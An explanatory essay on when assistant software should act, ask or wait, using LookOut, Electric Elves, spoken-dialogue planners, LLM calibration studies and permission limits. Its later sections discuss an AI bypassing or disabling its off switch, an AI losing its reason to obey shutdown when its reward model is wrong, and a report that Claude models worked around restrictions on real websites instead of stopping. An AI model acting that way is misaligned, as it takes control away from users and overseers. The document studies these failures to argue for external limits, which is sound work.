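In proofreading, each reading is expected to find fewer misprints than the one before, so the one-stage rule is optimal. Suppose a text has ten misprints on average, each reading finds half of those left, and a reading is worth the effort only if it is expected to find more than one. The expected finds are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, so the proofreader should stop after three readings. An assistant can likewise consider one question at a time if it starts with its most useful question and gains less from each later one, whatever the answers.

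But suppose the user asks for a table for lunch with Bob and doesn't say which of three days or which of three restaurants. As in the running example, the right booking has a utility of 1, a wrong one 0, and no booking 0.4. If the assistant asks only about the day, it still has a one-in-three chance of picking the right restaurant. Booking then has an expected utility of 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 for booking nothing, so the answer is worthless. The one-stage rule therefore recommends doing nothing, although asking both questions would give 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

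Looking one question ahead errs only by making the assistant stop asking too soon, so the assistant can save computation by looking two questions ahead only when the first check would have it stop. Alternatively, it can ask about the day and the restaurant in one message, which turns the plan back into a single choice.

A designer can include some later effects in the one-shot rule by adding them to *c*. If each question makes the next few slightly more tiresome, the designer can estimate the total harm and add it to *c* for the present question. The safety margin for a limited number of questions can also be added to *c*. This doesn't work when the size of the effect depends on what the assistant does later, as with Friday's repeated postponements.

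### Better answers tomorrow

Waiting can provide evidence about what the user wants, as when someone starts typing a reply. It can also improve the user's answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that as a meeting approaches, people predict more accurately whether they will be on time, so an agent may do well to delay its question if the meeting is far off.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant could ask whether the user wants lunch with Bob on Thursday. One in five answers given on Monday will be wrong, but the user will know by Thursday morning. With a goal probability of 0.5, Monday's answer is worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so asking on Monday gains 0.06 after subtracting the 0.1 lost by asking. In a one-shot comparison of acting, asking and doing nothing, asking at once comes out best. If Bob doesn't mind waiting, asking on Thursday gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20. Adding "ask on Thursday"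 as an option is enough to correct the mistake here, because the designer knows in advance when the better evidence will come.

The decision is harder when the evidence depends on somebody else's choices. If Bob's assistant is likely to postpone the lunch anyway, the user's assistant should wait for that decision and may never have to ask. But Bob's assistant might also be waiting for the user's assistant to decide. Scerri and colleagues left such interactions to future work, expecting them to make the reasoning much more complex.

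### How often longer strategies are best

Scerri and colleagues generated random decision problems to see whether longer strategies matter outside Electric Elves. Each problem had 3 to 25 people or programs that could make the decision, with random reply rates and decision quality. One agent could always decide instantly, but less well than any of the others. The penalty for waiting rose exponentially, at a rate that varied by problem, and postponements had a random penalty and benefit.

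The best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting costs grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, which was to give the decision to whoever makes it best and wait. When costs grew fast, most had two steps, giving the best decision-maker a brief chance and then taking the decision back. Strategies varied most in length when costs grew at intermediate rates, but usually had fewer than eight steps, even with 25 possible decision-makers.

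The 70% depends on how the researchers generated the problems, so it is weak evidence of how often an everyday assistant needs a plan. An assistant with one user has far fewer places to send a decision than one with 25 candidates. Exponentially rising costs also favour taking control back, by Lemma 1. And a count of steps doesn't show how much utility the best single step would have lost. The more useful finding, which matches the theory, is that the best choice tends to shift from one step to a short time-out as costs rise faster.

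The right strategy can be simple, as it was for the auctions Electric Elves held to choose a presenter for the weekly research meeting. Members' agents submitted bids over several days, and the software had to decide when to close the auction. Waiting longer could bring a better bid or give the human team leader time to choose, but it left the presenter less time to prepare. The software chose the presenter in five of the seven auctions. The leader chose in the other two, in exceptional circumstances such as a first visit by a guest.

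The developers first used an MDP to decide when to close an auction, because one had worked for meetings. They noticed that it followed the same pattern every time. The meetings were alike, so the penalty for waiting was the same, and differences between individual bidders evened out across the group. They replaced the MDP with three lines of code and checked these against the logs of three auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the new code would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23%. In a four-day auction, the largest difference is about six hours.

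Those three lines encoded a fixed two-step plan rather than a one-shot rule. The plan left the decision open to the team leader for a time, then had the software make it, with the timing dependent on how many bids had come in. The developers could plan this in advance because the situation hardly changed from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues add that in such settings even C4.5, the decision-tree program behind Friday's early failures, might learn the right strategy from little data. Friday's meetings were different because the user moved about and the meetings varied in importance.

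### Short and long planning in spoken dialogue

Few studies directly compare short-term and long-term planning. The closest comparison comes from spoken dialogue, where a system that may have misheard a command must decide whether to carry it out or check first. *The Markov Assumption in Spoken Dialogue Management* (Paek and Chickering, 2005) builds several systems that make this decision for a voice-controlled web browser.

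Training and testing took place in a simulation. A speech synthesiser produced commands such as "go back", often over background noise, and a speech recogniser listed possible matches. The system could then carry out the top guess, offer the top three for confirmation, ask for a repeat, or ignore the sound. It had at most three turns. The right command earned 100 points, the wrong one lost 100, and each question lost 75. Even if a question was certain to lead to the right command, it would leave the system with only 25 points, so asking was better than carrying out the top guess only if that guess was less than 62.5% likely to be right.

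Four of the models were MDPs or close relatives that planned over the remaining turns. A fifth treated the turns as unrelated. The sixth was a small decision tree that did no planning at run time. It used the system's observations to predict the total reward each action would earn by the end of the dialogue.

Across 1,000 test commands with background chatter, the model that treated turns as unrelated did worst, behind even a system that always carried out the top guess, because it had no record of whether its last action had been a request to repeat or a list of choices. The four planning models all took the same actions and led for the first 500 commands. The model that predicted total reward then overtook them and finished with the highest score. It used 9 variables and 19 branching points, compared with 90 and 1,096 for the full MDP.

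This supports a one-shot rule whose utilities come from complete outcomes. The winning model didn't have to simulate the next turn, because the totals it had learned to predict already included the effects of later turns. The equivalent in LookOut would be taking the 0.9 for asking from records of how such conversations ended.

The margin shouldn't carry much weight. The models had finished learning before the test, so the change of lead halfway through probably reflects which commands happened to come up. Paek and Chickering hesitate to generalise from a small set of commands and a dialogue of three turns, and they acknowledge that the MDP might have come out ahead with better-chosen variables. A longer dialogue would also give a planner more turns to plan for.

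Later dialogue research moved to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the system can't see the true state, such as what the user wants, so it plans with probabilities over the possibilities. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, recounts that early work on "toy" systems confirmed the benefits of this approach but that applying it directly was difficult. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write that the main obstacle is the impractical amount of computation needed for exact modelling and optimisation.

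Language-model agents face the same obstacle in a harder form. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their full problem as a POMDP, but REVOIR looks only one question ahead because existing planning programs can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Its good results show that looking one question ahead is better than not calculating at all, but they don't show how much more looking two questions ahead would add.

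Tang and colleagues find in their survey that many experiments on planning with language models begin when it is already the system's turn to speak. This leaves another gap, because such experiments can test whether planning improves what a system says but not whether it improves the decision to stay silent, where the value of waiting matters most.

### What a planner has to know

A plan needs more estimates than a one-shot rule does, such as reply times and the utility lost by waiting, but some are easy to collect. For the 12-minute time-out, the assistant needs only the share of questions that go unanswered and the average time of the replies that come. If 30 out of 100 past questions went unanswered, the true share is probably between about 21% and 39%. This uncertainty matters little for the time-out, because at a true share of 20% or 40%, waiting 12 minutes loses less than 0.002 compared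 with the ideal limit. Whether to ask at all is less certain, because the answer changes at a share of 37%, which is within that range, but a mistake near that point also loses very little.

Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the average reply time in Friday's MDP. The number of states in which Friday asked its user fell fairly suddenly at a certain reply time and changed little on either side of it. That reply time depended on the penalty for asking. A designer whose users reply far faster or far more slowly than that needs only a rough estimate of their reply time.

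Learning a whole policy takes much more data. Paek and Chickering used over 20,000 simulated sessions for the first turn, over 10,000 for the first two and over 5,000 for all three, with the numbers falling because many sessions ended early. An assistant that asked its user 20 questions a week would take about 19 years to collect 20,000 examples, and by then the user's habits would have changed. Planners in this field therefore tend to rely on simulated users or on designers' estimates, as Friday's planner did for reply times.

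Real logs also leave out the information a planner most needs when deciding whether to stay silent. Tang and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback when a user rejects bad help, but gets none on whether the user needed help when it stayed silent. Methods that only predict when to step in take little compute but can't easily represent the value of waiting. Methods with an explicit model of the user can calculate that value, but any errors in the model affect the result.

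## Wrong numbers and limits on acting

Whether the software makes a single comparison or plans a sequence, its choice depends on the numbers it has. If the goal probability or the utilities are wrong, a poor option can appear to be the best one, and the software can choose it.

### Half the training mail, a tenth of the inbox

Half of the 1,000 messages that first trained LookOut's classifier were relevant to the calendar. Suppose only a tenth of the mail in a real inbox is relevant, and the classifier gives a message a goal probability of 0.8. That figure would be right if half the inbox were relevant. Bayes' rule corrects it most easily in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

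corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of relevance in real mail / odds of relevance in training mail).

The reported odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds of relevance are 1/9 in real mail and 1 in the training mail, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of about 0.31. This correction assumes that relevant messages look the same in both collections, and that irrelevant ones do too.

With the running example's utilities, a version of LookOut that can only act or do nothing opens the calendar, because the estimated probability of 0.8 is above the action threshold of 0.571. At the true probability of 0.31, acting has an expected utility of 0.31 and doing nothing has 0.68, so the mistake lowers expected utility by 0.37. A version that can also ask does so at 0.8, and the error does no harm because asking is still the best choice at 0.31, with an expected utility of 0.76.

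An error in *p* matters only if it takes the estimate across a threshold. If it makes the software choose wrongly between acting and doing nothing, the loss is

(B + C) × distance between the true probability and p*,

which here is 1.4 × (0.571 − 0.308) = 0.37.

The option to ask gives less protection when the estimated probability is high. If the 0.9 for Bob's message were also an uncorrected score, the true probability would be 0.5. LookOut would open the calendar, with an expected utility of 0.50, although asking would give 0.80. Overconfidence is usually more harmful than excessive doubt. If users answer correctly, a needless question lowers utility by at most 0.1, but acting without asking can lower it by up to 0.7 compared with asking.

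Horvitz describes no correction for the share of relevant mail, but LookOut kept learning from its user's own messages, which would have gradually reduced the error. If it gave every stored message equal weight, then after 1,000 real messages its training set would be 30% relevant. The message that scored 0.8 would still score about 0.63, and its score would fall below 0.571 only after about 1,700 messages. The formula corrects the error immediately, but somebody has to estimate the share of relevant mail.

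Accuracy figures are also misleading when users rarely need help. In this inbox, software that never offered help would be right about 90% of messages. Tang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often users needed help before anything else.

### Calibration and discrimination in language models

Many newer assistants get their probabilities by asking a language model how confident it is. The expected-utility rule works well only if these numbers have good calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, so an error of 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate successes from failures by giving successes higher confidence. It is usually measured as the chance that a random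 success gets a higher score than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Calibration alone is not enough. A classifier that gave every email a probability of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated for the inbox above, but LookOut would never do anything.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents review finished work on 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when it was 27%. A simple rescaling of GPT's estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But GPT's discrimination, which measures how well the estimates separate correct work from incorrect work, was only 0.58, and rescaling can't improve that. A rule that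 used the rescaled numbers would therefore have little basis for choosing which work to send to a person.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to LookOut's problem because it studies a model's uncertainty about what a person meant. In a collaborative puzzle, a person described a piece and the model had to pick it out of 24. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its own output averaged 97%. When the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was, it gave its chosen piece 55% on average, close to its actual accuracy. Even so, discrimination, meaning how well the probabilities separated correct choices from wrong ones, was only 0.65.

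The models' stated beliefs became less certain when instructions were vaguer, as they should. They hardly changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, although errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often chose a lookalike with almost as much confidence as when they chose the right piece. An assistant that assigns a high probability to the wrong Anna will likewise not ask which one the user meant.

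Models also often fail to ask when they can detect a problem. In the image version of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap in older models. Most could identify 60–80% of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when told to answer the same questions. Part of this gap may come from the instruction to answer. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

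In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents perform when they have to ask for missing information. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover a fact by asking a simulated colleague about it, but often had to start work before it could notice the gap. With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 39.3%, the best result of four models. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

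The drop is larger than would be expected in everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could complete only with every missing fact. Labs have also released stronger models since. A more informative result is that the four models obtained only 14–61% of the missing facts in the database tasks, although asking was easy.

Training can improve both confidence and asking. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it then completed more tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state its chance of completing a household task in a text simulation. Part of the reward was

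1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average this is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

Discrimination in the early steps improved less, by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions are therefore useful for deciding whether an assistant should start a task alone, but less useful for deciding whether it should stop halfway and ask.

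Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fits a correction on questions with known answers, then passes a question to a person whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Like LookOut's classifier, such a correction can fail if the questions people ask differ from those used to fit it.

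### When the question disappears

The expected-utility rule does not guarantee that users will be consulted, because the software asks only when it estimates that asking has the highest expected utility. An error in the probabilities or utilities behind that estimate can therefore take a decision away from the user without anyone noticing.

An unwanted reply accepting Bob's invitation is a loss of 4, so LookOut should send the reply without asking only when the goal probability *p* is above 0.975. If the designer underestimates C by reusing the calendar's 0.8, this threshold falls to 0.875. When *p* is 0.9, LookOut then sends the reply without asking, although asking would have been better by 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.30.

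An overconfident estimate has the same effect. If LookOut estimates a 99% chance that users want replies they actually want only 70% of the time, it sends them all. The user loses an average of 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.1 more per reply than if LookOut had asked.

Setting the thresholds by hand doesn't solve this, because the software still compares its own estimate with them. In the inbox above, LookOut's classifier would report 95% when the corrected figure is 68%, so a user who allowed action only above 90% would get little protection.

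*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that confidence can directly control whether a model acts. The researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 27B to raise or lower its confidence. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. The change gave the model no new knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

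Software could instead act, tell the user when it is unsure, and leave the user to step in. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people who judged recorded moves from the puzzle. The table shows how often people accepted a move when they could not see the board and the AI's message described the piece it had placed.

| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
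| Description only | 79% | 57% |
| Doubt added to about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Doubt added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

Expressions of doubt helped when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When the researchers used GPT-4.1's own uncertainty instead, people rejected many more correct moves and only a few more wrong ones. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence was no better than guessing at distinguishing correct moves from wrong ones.

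### The off-switch game

So far, software has asked when uncertain because an answer is useful. By the same reasoning, uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a person. The robot is considering an action with utility U for that person, compared with 0 if the robot is off. The person knows U, but the robot does not.

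The robot can bypass the off switch and act, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or presses the switch.

If the person always chooses correctly, the robot acts when U is positive and stops when U is negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. The gain over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit if the action is good and the expected harm avoided if it is bad.

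For LookOut's calendar, these amounts are *p* × B and (1 − *p*) × C, so the gain equals the value of a correct answer, which is 0.08 for Bob's message. In the game, waiting does not lower utility. If it lowered utility by 0.1, as asking a question does in LookOut, the robot would bypass the switch for that message.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence of what those people want. A robot gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision if it is certain of the action's utility to that person, or if it treats the press of the switch as a random event.

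An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by adding as much doubt as they like. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes worse choices, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. The argument therefore depends on the robot being well calibrated.

### Mistaken people and wrong models

The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

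With the calendar's utilities, a robot that is more than 92.3% sure should act without deferring to a person who makes one wrong decision in ten, even if waiting has no downside. The same threshold applies to LookOut's choice between acting and asking when it misrecognizes one answer in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

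σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot.

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance that the person allows the action rises with U. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks when it expects the action to be very good or very bad. If the incentive is negative, the robot follows its own judgement.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that works out their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. But the machine needs a good model of the person to do this, and it may be just as confident in a bad one.

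Carey (2017) makes this objection to the whole approach in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the game, a machine tries to serve goals that only the person knows. Carey shows that a machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown instruction if an error has reversed a sign in its representation of the reward. He argues that many other errors could have the same effect.

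Even a base-rate error could be enough to make LookOut act when it should ask. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.68, and the person makes one wrong decision in ten. Since 0.95 is above the 0.923 threshold for acting without asking, LookOut opens the calendar. At the true probability, the expected utility of opening it is only 0.15 higher than that of doing nothing, whereas asking would have been 0.34 higher. LookOut applied the theory correctly, and nothing in the theory indicated that the estimate might be wrong.

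Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work. They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, gather the information and then make the decision itself.

### Prohibitions, requirements and permission

Another way to protect users is to remove some decisions from the calculation. In Electric Elves, users could forbid or require their Friday agent to enter certain states or take certain actions. For example, some users allowed the agent only to ask in certain situations. Such a rule would suit someone who always answers when they are in the office at meeting time.

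Scerri and colleagues made these limits absolute. Friday's planner could use a policy only if it had no chance of reaching a forbidden state and was certain to reach every required one. It then chose the remaining policy with the highest expected utility. The researchers added these limits because users may know more than the designer about how they will respond, but can seldom express that knowledge as rewards and probabilities.

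Limits can combine to rule out every action in some situation. The planner must then avoid that situation by ruling out any earlier action that might lead there. In the example of lunch with Bob, suppose the assistant can't postpone, and the user forbids it to decide on its own at noon or to keep Bob waiting after noon. If the user hasn't replied by noon, the assistant has no permitted action.

Asking at 11:50 has a 37% chance of leading to that situation, so the planner rules out asking too. The assistant then has to decide at once without consulting the user, who wanted to keep control of the decision. The expected utility is 0.60 instead of 0.69.

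Tang and colleagues similarly argue that permission should restrict which actions an AI agent can take, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh any penalty for acting without it. Suppose LookOut subtracts 0.3 from the utility of sending a reply without permission. If a question lowers utility by only 0.1, asking is always better than sending. But if the user is busy and a question lowers utility by 0.5, LookOut sends the reply without asking whenever *p* is above 0.95. If permission instead restricts the available actions, LookOut can't send the reply without it at any probability, but can still ask for permission or do nothing.

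In this model, a separate record lists what the user has allowed, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent or withdrawal of consent changes the record. Neither a prediction that the user would agree nor the user's habit of accepting similar actions counts as permission.

Tang and colleagues add a risk limit that excludes any action whose chance of severe harm is above a set maximum. This limit still depends on the software's estimates. If the maximum is 1% and the software estimates the risk as 0.5% when it is really 5%, the action remains available. The permission record avoids this weakness, although the software must still recognise which actions need permission.

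A limit also has to work in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a reason to enforce limits outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run.

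### The price of a fixed limit

Fixed limits add questions, including many that the expected-utility rule would be right to omit. Suppose the user has to approve every reply, and LookOut gives each one a 99% probability of being wanted. If that figure is correct, asking 100 questions lowers utility by 10 and prevents one unwanted reply, which adds back 4, for a net loss of 6. If the true figure is 90%, the same questions prevent ten unwanted replies, which adds back 40, for a net gain of 30. The limit is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the true figure is 90% rather than 99%.

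Given the evidence on overconfidence, a one-in-six chance is plausible when software starts a new kind of task, but less so after thousands of replies with hardly any complaints. The calculation also assumes that users read each question, so people who approve by habit get less protection.

Limits can also block useful actions. A user who forbids lunchtime meetings may rule out the only hour when everyone is free. If Bob needs an answer while the user is on a flight, an assistant without permission to reply must let the invitation lapse, even if it correctly predicts that the user would accept.

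Designers can reduce both problems by applying limits only where mistakes are serious. Tang and colleagues suggest separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments. LookOut could then use expected utility to decide whether to open the calendar, where a mistake loses 0.8, but always need permission to send a reply, where a mistake loses 4. Wrong estimates could still make LookOut open an unwanted window, but not send Bob a reply.
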